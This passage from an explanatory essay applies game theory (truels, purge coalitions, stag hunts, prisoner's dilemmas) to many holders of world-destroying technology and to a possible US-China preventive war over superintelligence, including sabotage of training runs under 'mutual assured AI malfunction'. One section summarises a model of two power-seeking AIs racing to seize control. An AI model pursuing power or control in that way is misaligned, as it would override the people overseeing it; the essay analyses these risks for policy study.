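A third holder makes an attack on Arden more likely, but it also reduces what Arden gains by striking first. In the basic stag hunt, Arden did better to strike if it thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 17 per cent. If Belmark and Corland each have an independent 10 per cent chance of attacking, the chance that at least one of them does is 19 per cent. But Arden would have to disarm both to be safe. If it attacks only Belmark, and there is a 10 per cent chance that Corland then destroys it, the value of striking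 a waiting Belmark falls from 8 to −2.8. With the other payoffs unchanged, Arden should now strike Belmark only if it thinks the chance of Belmark attacking is above 56 per cent.

### Three-person duels

Game theorists study some of these effects with the truel, a duel between three people. Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, describe a version in which chance decides who shoots next. The chosen player picks a target and either hits or misses. Players may not form alliances, and the game continues until one is left.

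Suppose Ann always hits, Bob hits 80 per cent of the time and Cat hits 50 per cent. If they chose their targets at random, their chances of winning would be proportional to their accuracy, at about 43, 35 and 22 per cent. But each does better to shoot at the more accurate of the other two, who would be the harder opponent in the duel that follows. Ann therefore aims at Bob, and Bob and Cat both aim at Ann.

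Bob's and Cat's accuracies add up to 1.3 and all three add up to 2.3, so Ann is the first to die with probability 1.3/2.3, or about 57 per cent. Otherwise Bob dies first, and Ann then beats Cat two times out of three. Her overall chance of surviving is therefore 29 per cent, the lowest of the three, although she is the best shot. Bob's is 34.8 per cent, and Cat, the worst shot, has the highest chance at 36.2 per cent.

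This reversal doesn't happen for every set of accuracies. Amengual and Toral found that a player who never misses is still the favourite for most combinations of the other two players' accuracies. But the best player's position gets worse as more people join, because all the others aim at the best shot. In simulations with four players, the most accurate player was usually eliminated first.

A weak player may do best not to shoot at anyone at first. Suppose the same three people take fixed turns, with Cat first, then Bob, then Ann. If Cat shoots at Ann and hits, Bob shoots at Cat next. If she fires into the air, Bob and Ann fight each other, and Cat gets the first shot at whoever is left. Firing into the air gives her a 54 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if she shoots at Ann.

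In a three-person duel, holding fire makes the most sense when nobody ever misses, which *Quantum two and three person duels* treats as the clearest form of the paradox. If Ann shoots Bob, Cat shoots Ann. Because whoever fires first is the next to die, all three can hold fire forever, provided each would rather live beside two armed rivals than die. Greater accuracy can therefore keep all three alive, although it would make a duel between two people more deadly.

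*On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that a player who passes gives an opponent no reason to shoot back, as far as the opponent's own survival is concerned. A weak state might try to pass by staying out of other countries' quarrels, but it would still have its weapons, and a rival might not trust it to keep passing.

Judging by truels, a country with a growing lead should expect the others to turn on it. In practice, governments also consider who is nearest and who has threatened them. After fighting the Soviet Union on their border in 1969, China moved closer to the United States. The United States was the stronger of the two, but the Soviet army was just across the border. Truels also leave out retaliation, since a player who has been shot cannot shoot back. If players could still fire after being shot, even two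 would have good reason to wait.

### Who gets purged

With more than two holders, some can ally against the rest. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled a ruling group in which members who together hold more than half of the group's power can purge the others. Members cannot make binding promises, so the winners of one purge can carry out another. Each member wants to survive and to hold as large a share of power as possible.

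Suppose three rulers, A, B and C, have power 3, 4 and 5, and any group with more than half of the total power can purge the rest. No ruler can do this alone, but any two can do it together. If A and B purge C, B then has 4 of the remaining 7 and can purge A, so A refuses to join. The weaker partner in any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so the three rulers stay together.

If a fourth ruler with power 10 joins, the total is 22, and the original three can purge him because they have 12 between them. They can do this safely, since they know that the group they return to is stable. He can't prevent it by offering one or two of them an alliance against the rest, because he would have more than half the power in any such alliance and could then purge his partners. So the strongest ruler is eliminated first, as in the truel.

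If a breakthrough raised one ruler's power from 5 to 8, he could purge the rulers with 3 and 4 by himself. A group can therefore be stable for years and then become unstable when one member gains power relative to the others, even if nobody's intentions have changed.

In the model, adding a member can make a group either more or less stable, so danger does not simply rise with the number of rulers. If the members have nearly equal power, two are unstable, because the slightly stronger one purges the other. Three are stable for the reason above. Four are unstable, because three of them can purge the fourth and then stop. By the same reasoning, groups of five or six purge all but three members. Seven are stable, because no smaller stable group among them has a majority. The next stable size is fifteen, so nine rulers would purge two and stop at seven.

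The rulers in this model trust no promises, as premise 2 requires, but some groups of them still last because each member can see who would suffer next.

The model assumes that a group's power is the sum of its members' power and that the winners of a purge lose nothing. Both assumptions fail if even the weakest ruler can destroy everyone. Suppose the group's total power is T, the intended victim has v of it, and there is a chance r that the victim destroys everyone before the purge succeeds. A successful purge would raise the share of another ruler with power c from c/T to c/(T − v), but the purge succeeds only with probability 1 − r. If rulers care only about their average share, the purge is worth attempting when r is less than v/T.

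The three rulers should therefore purge the ruler with power 10 only if the chance of ruin is below 10/22, or 45 per cent. For a victim with 1 per cent of the total power, the limit is 1 per cent. Removing a very weak ruler gains the others so little that even an unreliable threat of retaliation protects him. This fits North Korea, whose small arsenal protects it from much stronger enemies. Real rulers would probably require a much lower risk than these limits allow, since few would accept a 40 per cent chance of death to increase their share of power.

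But the others also lose the ability they had in the original model to purge a member who becomes reckless. If he has a world-destroying weapon, they must hope that he dies, that his own officers stop him, or that they can disarm him without his noticing. They also have more reason to act before a newcomer gets such a weapon, as Israel did in Iraq and Syria.

### People who want destruction

So far, the holders have wanted to live and to rule. A larger group might include someone who wants to destroy. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) models this risk as part of a broader question about how many people with different values should share power after an intelligence explosion if the aim is the best possible future. Its rough answer is between 10,000 and a million.

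Having more powerholders is useful mainly because it raises the chance of including a "bodhisattva", a term borrowed from Buddhism for someone strongly motivated to pursue the correct values. "Rivals" want the same distant resources as bodhisattvas but for an incompatible purpose, and "easygoers" care mostly about a good life nearby. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the world achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A group of 100 people then achieves about 1 per cent of the possible value on average, because it probably includes neither, and a group of 10,000 achieves 43 per cent. Larger groups can achieve at most 50 per cent on average.

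Forethought adds "destroyers", people who would destroy enormous value if they could, for instance by setting off a chain reaction that wrecks the universe. A single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. Forethought's "wild guess" is that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, with each power of ten in between equally likely. Averaging over that range gives the following chances.

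| Powerholders | Chance of at least one destroyer |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 million | 56% |
| 100 million | 98% |

At these rates, going from 10,000 people to a million raises the average achievement from 43 to 50 per cent if there is no destroyer, but makes a destroyer much more likely. The gains also stop at about 10,000 people in Forethought's version.

The upper end of the range comes mainly from goods that everybody values a little. If each person values such a good only a millionth as much as their own pet project, at least a million people must contribute before the deal is worthwhile for any of them. Forethought also expects powerful people to think better about their values if they meet equals who disagree with them, but most of that benefit comes from the first 10 to 100 people.

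The essay acknowledges that these numbers are uncertain. The model assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen people do, but a group that seized power together would probably be much more alike. It leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of person who tends to win a coup. It also assumes that the correct moral view values each extra unit of resources equally, however many there already are. Forethought thinks that correcting for all this would favour sharing power among more people, and its best guess for the ideal number is above the range its models give. It also doubts that one person could destroy so much alone.

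The model leaves out attacks made out of fear or by mistake, so it can't show how likely self-destruction is, but the table helps with that question. If nine powerful people were a random sample of humanity, the chance that any of them wanted destruction for its own sake would be about 1 in 10,000. Rulers are not a random sample, and people who fight their way to power may well be more ruthless than average. But even if they were 100 times more likely to be destroyers, the chance would be only about 1 in 100. Fear and error are therefore much more worrying than a love of destruction when there are only a handful of holders, though with a million holders the destroyers alone would be a serious problem.

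### When attack beats defence

A lone destroyer is dangerous only if others can't stop him. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre sets out conditions under which they couldn't. Tyre asks when the first owners of a powerful AI would need to carry out a pivotal act, which here means stopping everyone else from building one.

One condition is that some form of attack is much easier than defending against it. Another is that a small advantage in intelligence outweighs a large advantage in resources. Tyre illustrates this with two AIs that each command a fleet of drones, one 50% smarter than the other. If the less intelligent AI could make up the difference with a few extra drones, a larger coalition can defeat a cleverer enemy, but if no realistic number would be enough, a slight lead in AI is enough to win. Tyre requires only one of these two conditions to hold, but also requires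 that somebody can develop the weapon cheaply or quietly.

Nuclear weapons meet the first condition but fail the third, which is largely why only nine states have them. The Modern War Institute similarly points out that the physics has been in textbooks for most of a century, but governments can withhold enriched uranium and precision equipment. The materials for AI are sold around the world, and the supply is growing. Training methods also keep improving, which makes a given level of AI cheaper each year. *Would concentration of power be bad* argues that enforcement would therefore have to become more and more invasive as the number of people needed to build something that destroys the world falls to a few.

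Tyre thinks the conditions probably hold, because attackers choose where to attack. Suppose there are 20 possible kinds of attack, each with a 5 per cent chance of being impossible to defend against. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them is, and an intelligent attacker would look for it. New technology also adds new kinds of attack, perhaps every few months if AI is doing the research, so a defence that works now may not work next year.

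Tyre also reports a reader's objection that an attacker may always find a weak point, but the weak point need not be fatal. Russia could choose any method of attacking Ukraine and still failed to conquer it. German submarines came close to cutting off Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost. Tyre replies that most attackers want to take things rather than destroy them, and that Russia could have destroyed Ukraine with nuclear weapons. That is true, but Russia would have run enormous risks because other powers could have responded. The reply is better evidence that a country can be destroyed than that anyone could destroy it safely.

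Speaking of one balance between attack and defence may also be misleading. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* defines the balance as the attacker's cost of achieving a particular aim divided by the defender's cost of preventing it, and notes that this ratio differs between plains, mountains and coasts. Nine holders would have 72 such ratios even for a single aim, because it may cost Arden much less to attack Belmark than it would cost Belmark to attack Arden.

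### Could defence keep up?

Defenders have many places to protect, and an attacker needs to get through only one. After the IRA tried to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984, it told her government that "we have only to be lucky once, you will have to be lucky always". *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* treats this imbalance as the main problem that defensive AI would have to solve. AI might solve part of it, since a power company could use AI to find every hole in its software before an attacker does. AI would help less against a new disease, because no one can quickly repair the weaknesses of eight billion human bodies.

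With many holders, an attacker can have the same difficulty. *Multipolar civilisation depends on maintaining an attacker's dilemma* uses "attacker's dilemma" to mean conditions in which attacking is not the best defence. Suppose Arden wants to disarm eight rivals, and each has an even chance of noticing the preparations in time to warn the others. If these chances are independent, Arden has about a 0.4 per cent chance of surprising them all. The rivals would have to share what they knew, and they might all miss the attack if they relied on similar software. But if they are willing to punish any attacker together, an attacker needs more than a lead over one of them. Tyre accepts that many roughly equal AIs could keep order in this way if the conditions favoured defence.

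The outcome also depends on timing. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AIs that seek power, one of which starts earlier. The first prepares an attack and the second prepares a defence. The first wins if preparing its attack takes less time than its head start plus the time the second needs to prepare its defence. Any head start is therefore enough if the attack and the defence take equally long to prepare. If each takes two months and the head start is one month, the first AI wins with a month to spare. If the attack takes six months instead, the defence is ready three months before it.

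In one example, the head start is probably months long, while attack and defence each take days, so the chance that a single AI ends up in control is at least 92 per cent. As in Herd's scenario of a one-off prisoner's dilemma with many players, the result is one winner rather than mutual destruction. But the basic model assumes that both AIs act as soon as they can, that they cannot bargain, and that an attack works perfectly unless the defence is complete. If attacks sometimes failed or the two AIs could make a deal, a small head start would be much less useful.

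Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nonetheless hope there will be many AIs. If each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant AI would have only that chance of being on humanity's side, but if there were many AIs, about a tenth would be. They add that this would be less reassuring if the AIs kept fighting each other, since people could die in those wars even if no AI was targeting them.

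If Arden invents a weapon that nobody can stop, its rivals will probably copy it, and Arden will need a defence of its own. An attacker therefore has a reason to work on both the weapon and a defence against it, unless it expects to eliminate all its rivals.

### From two nuclear powers to nine

The number of nuclear-armed states grew from two in 1949 to five by the end of 1964 and nine today. South Africa also built a few bombs and then gave them up. None of these states has fired a nuclear weapon at another. If mutual deterrence failed as numbers grew, one might expect to have seen signs of it by now. This record is consistent with Waltz's 1981 argument that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons would be better than a rapid spread or none at all, because each new owner and its enemies would become more cautious. Sagan, by contrast, expected new owners to have accidents and badly controlled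 armies.

Since 1949, states with the bomb have held it for a combined total of roughly 500 years. If each holder had independently had a 1 per cent chance per year of starting a nuclear war with another, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been less than 1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent per year, it would have been about 60 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence against the higher rate but compatible with the lower one. Even at the lower rate, nine holders would have a 36 per cent chance of nuclear war over 50 years.

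The danger also didn't obviously rise with each new nuclear state. The Cuban missile crisis happened when only four states had nuclear weapons, and the two that nearly fought were the first two to get them. Later nuclear states have been less cautious than Waltz might have hoped. India and Pakistan fought around Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025. Both times they stopped before using nuclear weapons, which suggests that deterrence can hold between newer and poorer nuclear powers, though it doesn't prevent smaller wars.

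The nine nuclear states are a weak test of what would happen with many holders of world-destroying technology. The United States and Russia own most of the warheads, and it is doubtful that the smallest arsenals could ruin both their owners' enemies and their owners. Perhaps seven or eight of the 36 pairs of states are seriously hostile, so the world has mostly had a few two-sided rivalries rather than one contest among nine. The materials for a bomb were also hard to get, which kept out nearly everyone who lacked a state, a budget and years to work on it.

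Each of the nine nuclear-armed states also has a government and territory that a rival can threaten. A thousand holders might include companies with offices in forty countries, religious sects, and individuals whose location nobody knows. Some would have nothing a victim could destroy in return, so mutual deterrence would fail with them regardless of how many other holders there were.

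## Would a state attack rather than lose the AI race?

The United States and China lead the race for advanced AI, and both have nuclear weapons. Some writers argue that if either country were about to build superintelligence, the other would attack the project even at the risk of nuclear war. Such an attack would be preventive under the Arden test, although several of these writers call it preemptive. The argument has four premises.

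1. The first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Its rival will see this coming in time to act.
3. The rival can stop the project by force.
4. The rival would rather risk nuclear war than lose.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use a version of this argument against Americans who want their country to race. Advocates of racing claim that the first country with superintelligence will dominate the others militarily, so a well-informed United States must build it first. But if this is true and China is equally well informed, an American project threatens China's survival, and China has good reason to attack it. The United States could race more safely if China did not understand the stakes, but that contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. It could race in secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide.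 China might also decide not to attack if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be close and the United States could easily lose.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of its superintelligence. Or it could keep control, but the people in command of the AI could become too powerful for democracy to survive. If the country had an independent 80 per cent chance of avoiding each of war, loss of control and the end of democracy, its chance of avoiding all three would be about 51 per cent.

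Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. Their argument therefore gives a good reason to fear war only to people who accept that assumption, as advocates of racing do.

### Would the winner have a decisive advantage?

The main reason to expect a decisive advantage is that an intelligence explosion could quickly widen a small lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they made AI progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

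But better AI would not be enough, Katzke and Futerman point out, unless it could also stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Fearon's countermeasures, such as moving submarines into inland lakes, might preserve the ability to retaliate. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, the AI policy researcher Delaney thinks the chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage is more than 50 per cent. A reader who had also looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent, because almost none of the weapons people imagine would reliably prevent retaliation. Both estimates are personal judgements that nobody has a good way to test.

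The winner might gain only what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls "subnuclear dominance", the power to subdue rivals without removing their nuclear deterrent. For instance, it might have a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's power grid and water supply. Losing to such a country would be very unpleasant, but the loser could still threaten nuclear war if the winner pushed it too far, so it has less reason to risk nuclear war beforehand. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if the winner lacks a decisive advantage, the losers could resist together and might catch up in time.

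### Would the rival see it coming?

The faster AI improves, the more likely the leader is to gain a decisive advantage, but the less time its rival has to notice. Suppose Beijing would need six months to recognise the danger and act. If American AI went from ordinary to unbeatable in three months, Beijing would be too late. If the same progress took ten years and China was never more than a year behind, the American lead might never become decisive. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (artificial superintelligence) suggests that progress over months to years could be fast enough for a decisive lead and still slow enough for China to respond.

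China could use satellites to see how large an American data centre is, and Delaney doubts that American companies can keep Chinese spies out. But satellites cannot show which programs are running inside, and companies may start to keep their best models for internal use. Even with accurate information about today's AI, Beijing would not know what AI could do in two years.

Delaney also reports that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If those doubts are wrong, China might be working on something else when the breakthrough comes. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence, which would make a preventive war less likely. Another of Delaney's readers thinks advanced AI will look like a harmless commercial product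 for most of its development, and that its military uses will appear so gradually that rivals never feel a sudden threat.

Beijing might therefore have to choose between attacking on weak evidence and waiting until the evidence was clear but an attack could no longer work.

### Could an attack stop the project?

*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out how one state might stop another's AI project. The state would begin with espionage. It might then try covert sabotage, such as getting an insider to tamper with the training data or disrupting the training so that the finished AI performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the chips' cooling systems or nearby power plants. It could then bomb the data centres and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

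Delaney includes more violent possibilities. China could assassinate leading AI researchers, or explode nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics across much of the country with an electromagnetic pulse. A few such explosions might set AI development back by years. But they would also be a nuclear attack, and an American president might retaliate before learning that the target was AI.

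*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney mentions the reply that computing power is still concentrated in few enough places to make sabotage fairly easy. Both could be right, because an attacker might need to hit only the sites training the most advanced AI, but the developers could then move the work elsewhere or spread it over many smaller sites.

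Developers could also put their data centres underground. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this would be too slow and expensive. Construction could take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the chips would be difficult, adding more later would be harder still, and a rival could sabotage the site while workers were building it. These are good reasons for a company not to build underground, but a government that believed the winner of the AI race would rule the world might think it worth the money.

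A successful attack may only delay the project. Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it slows American AI by at least six months. The attacker might then have to attack again, as the United States and Israel did in Iran, but unlike Iran, the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Would it risk nuclear war?

*Superintelligence Strategy* recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". People who believed it would rather risk nuclear war than be defeated, and officials in an AI race might think the same. Delaney expects China to take great risks to protect its sovereignty. The United States could promise to leave China alone, but nobody could enforce the promise once America had a decisive advantage. Arden faced the same commitment problem with Belmark's shield.

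But Delaney points out that even if a decisive advantage made the United States sure of defeating China, it might still decide that a war would do it more harm than good, particularly if a few Chinese missiles might survive. If Beijing expected America to decide this, losing the AI race would look less terrible.

Rendall and colleagues compare the choice to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war. They also find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. The missiles in Cuba were obviously weapons, yet Kennedy chose a blockade over bombing.

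A simple calculation shows how much the decision to attack depends on what Beijing believes. Suppose Beijing values China's present position at 1, American domination at 0.2, and ruin in a nuclear war at 0. Suppose also that an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the American project, and ignore any harm to China from attacking other than nuclear war.

If Beijing thinks superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of giving the United States a decisive advantage, waiting is worth 0.6. An attack that doesn't lead to nuclear war is worth 0.8, the average of 1 if it works and 0.6 if it fails. Attacking is therefore better if the chance of nuclear war is below 25 per cent. If Beijing puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 10 per cent, waiting is worth 0.92 and an attack that doesn't lead to nuclear war is worth 0.96, so attacking is better only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 4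 per cent. Whether an attack makes sense could therefore depend on the question Delaney and his reader disagree about.

Sabotage is much easier to justify than bombing. Suppose a cyberattack has only a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. Even if Beijing sees only a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would be decisive, the cyberattack is worth trying if it has at least about a 6 per cent chance of working. So a war over AI would be more likely to start with sabotage that escalates than with a missile strike.

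In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed political variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applied them to AGI in three scenarios. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and thought a country was more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

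A country that already had AGI may be more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a rival would be to attack to prevent one, even though the rival has more to fear. The country with AGI would know what the technology could do and would be attacking a weaker opponent, while the rival would have to attack a stronger one based on a forecast. The American nuclear monopoly is a partial counterexample, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. But the United States did not then have a decisive strategic advantage, and a country with AGI might.

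### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that nobody would have to carry out these attacks. If every country knows that its rivals will sabotage any attempt to dominate them with AI, it has little reason to try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. They expect it to delay superintelligence and to give countries a reason to accept inspections, because rivals are less likely to attack data centres that a country can show are harmless.

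Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from mutual assured destruction because a country threatens to attack another that has not attacked anyone, rather than to retaliate. If the threat does not deter the other country, carrying it out is a preventive attack and could start a war.

Critics doubt that countries would know when to attack. A nuclear strike is a single, obvious event, but an AI project can grow in steps too small to justify a war. If the United States added 10 per cent more chips every month, it would have almost ten times as many after two years.

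Delaney gives two answers from supporters of MAIM. The first is that an unclear limit can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot. The second is that China could show where its limit was by starting with small attacks, which would leave time to negotiate.

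The second answer works only if the United States realises it has been attacked. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which makes sabotage easier to hide. Sabotage that looks like a bug may slow a project, but it won't serve as a warning. The United States might also mistake a real bug for sabotage and retaliate for an attack that never happened.

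The RAND essay also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that AI systems inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the project keeps to agreed limits, so nobody learns its secrets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang admit this is speculative. Inspections also might not always calm a rival. Delaney warns that a country could become more worried, and more likely to attack, if it learned how advanced the other side's AI was.

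Another problem is that MAIM requires countries to stay vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests formal understandings not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even want American developers to forgo the strongest computer security, so that China could see what they were doing. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for preventing terrorists from stealing dangerous models. Companies might struggle to keep their security weak enough for Chinese spies to monitor them but strong enough to stop anyone else from getting in.

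*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends almost the opposite. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. A resilient industry would give China less to gain from sabotage. But if China saw that the industry would soon be safe from attack, it might attack first. The most dangerous time would then be while the United States was still building that resilience, much as a new nuclear power is in most danger just before it has a usable weapon.

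The threat of sabotage could also give each side a reason to move fast and hide its progress, which MAIM is meant to discourage. According to the RAND essay, a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent the attack altogether.

Escalation is probably the most serious worry. Data centres are closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, so an attack on one may do more damage than the attacker intended. If hackers shut down a power plant to stop a training run, they might also shut down a hospital. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance on what each level of attack means, and developing better cyberattacks so that nobody needs to use missiles. These steps would help at the lower levels of attack, but they would do less to restrain a government that had tried sabotage, seen it fail and still believed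 it was about to lose everything.

Delaney puts the chance that the threat would work at about 25 per cent, the product of three estimates. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he puts the chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months at about 60 per cent. If it did so, he sees about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

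The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance that China would carry out effective sabotage, and a 17 per cent chance that it would do so and the United States would refuse to back down. The second outcome need not lead to nuclear war, because the sabotage might be a cyberattack and the United States might repair the damage and continue. The 17 per cent estimate could also be too high because, as Delaney says, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, and the United States is less likely to race if it expects China to attack.

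### What the race games assume

Two RAND papers study the race with game theory. The first, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline speed or to accelerate by spending less on safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of getting AGI first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets it first with probability x, which is below one half. If at least one country accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents disasters such as losing control of the AI.

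Accelerating against a slow rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the gain is worth more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is worth less than c, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating against a slow rival is then worth 16 before counting the cost of a disaster. The payoffs to one country are as follows.

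| Outcome | If c is 10 | If c is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates and the rival goes slowly | 66 | 51 |
| It goes slowly and the rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

When c is 25, a country should accelerate only if it thinks its rival is more than 36 per cent likely to accelerate. If c were 160, the threshold would be 90 per cent. A greater disaster (a higher c) makes countries more cautious here, unlike in the earlier stag hunt, because a country that accelerates against a slow rival is the one creating the danger.

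In this model it always makes sense to accelerate if the rival does, because the added danger lowers each country's payoff by the same amount, c, whether one country accelerates or both do. If c were 10 but the second country's acceleration lowered each payoff by another 20, each country would get 30 if both accelerated. A country whose rival was accelerating would then do better to go slowly and get 34. The game would be chicken, and each country would try to convince the other that it would accelerate whatever happened.

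Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries agree about the danger. If they disagree, the less worried country can start a race by itself. For example, if Washington thought c was 10 and Beijing thought it was 25, Washington would accelerate whatever Beijing did, and Beijing would have to accelerate too if it knew this.

In a longer version, the countries choose their speed each round until AGI arrives, and they earn smaller returns from AI in the meantime. If each must keep the same speed throughout, both can go slowly as long as (1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] is less than C − F. Here p is the chance each round that AGI does not arrive, C is a country's return while both go slowly, and F is its return if it alone accelerates.

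With c at 10, the part in square brackets is 6. If AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving each round, the payoff from going slowly must be only about 0.7 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating. If the chance is one in two, it must be 6 higher. So a race becomes harder to avoid as AGI gets closer. In both cases, going slowly must have the higher payoff before AGI arrives, but companies that accelerate seem likely to earn more, at least at first. The threat of a permanent race after any cheating can also keep both countries slow, but it loses its force once AGI might arrive before the punishment.

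The model above does not let either country attack the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) describes a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the first version, a prisoner's dilemma played once, both countries choose sabotage even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI, and finds that each addition makes the competition worse.

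The prospects for cooperation improve only when Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control. As in Abraham and colleagues' paper, rivals have a reason to cooperate if they fear the technology enough compared with what they could gain by winning.

*Against racing to AGI* uses a prisoner's dilemma to illustrate how advocates of racing see the choice. Racing alone is worth 4 to a country, shared restraint 3, a race between both countries 2, and going slowly while the other races 0. Katzke and Futerman think racing alone is worse than shared restraint, because it risks war, loss of control and tyranny at home. They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and expect a country to race only if it thinks the other will. By contrast, Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House volume that faster AGI development could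 make relations between the great powers more stable.

Each author chose the payoffs, so we can use the games to see what people disagree about, but not to determine who is right. To predict what the United States and China will do, we need to know how their leaders see the race.

### What Washington and Beijing seem to believe

American politicians often talk as if superintelligence would be decisive. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. But Katzke and Futerman found at the end of that year that the idea had not yet affected policy much.

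CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* collected statements from September 2026. President Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing regulation through would lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would prefer American ones.

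Such statements support the first premise but are not evidence that these politicians believe the fourth. If the president thought China would risk nuclear war to avoid losing, he would have good reason not to announce that the winner would take everything. The slogans may mostly be about commerce and prestige. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened AI-related export controls, which would be strange if its leaders thought the exports might help decide who ruled the world.

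Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. It doesn't talk or act as if it were, at least in public, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China's race has been created and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than most officials and benefit from policies that favour speed.

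China's leaders seem to take some of the dangers seriously. According to CBS News, Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026 and called a month later for countries to work together to keep AI under human control. But the Chinese government has rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the government sees such calls as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

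If Beijing believed that American superintelligence would end its independence, it should welcome a slowdown that applied to both countries. Its refusal suggests that it either doesn't believe this or doesn't expect the slowdown to be fair. The second explanation is plausible. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace, he also wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". Katzke and Futerman had warned that his earlier call for "robust military superiority" gave China and Russia clear reason to worry.

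None of the officials quoted by CBS News threatened to attack the other country's data centres. Either government might be secretly preparing sabotage, but a secret threat can't deter anyone. So if MAIM is already in force, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim, neither government is saying so. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how either country might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops, which allows for many outcomes short of one country ruling the other.

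On this evidence, neither government acts as if all four premises were true. That could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues think a country would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's AI were clearly in an intelligence explosion. Delaney adds that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. Officials who dismiss superintelligence today might have only months to reconsider, and would have to do it during a crisis.

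### Taiwan

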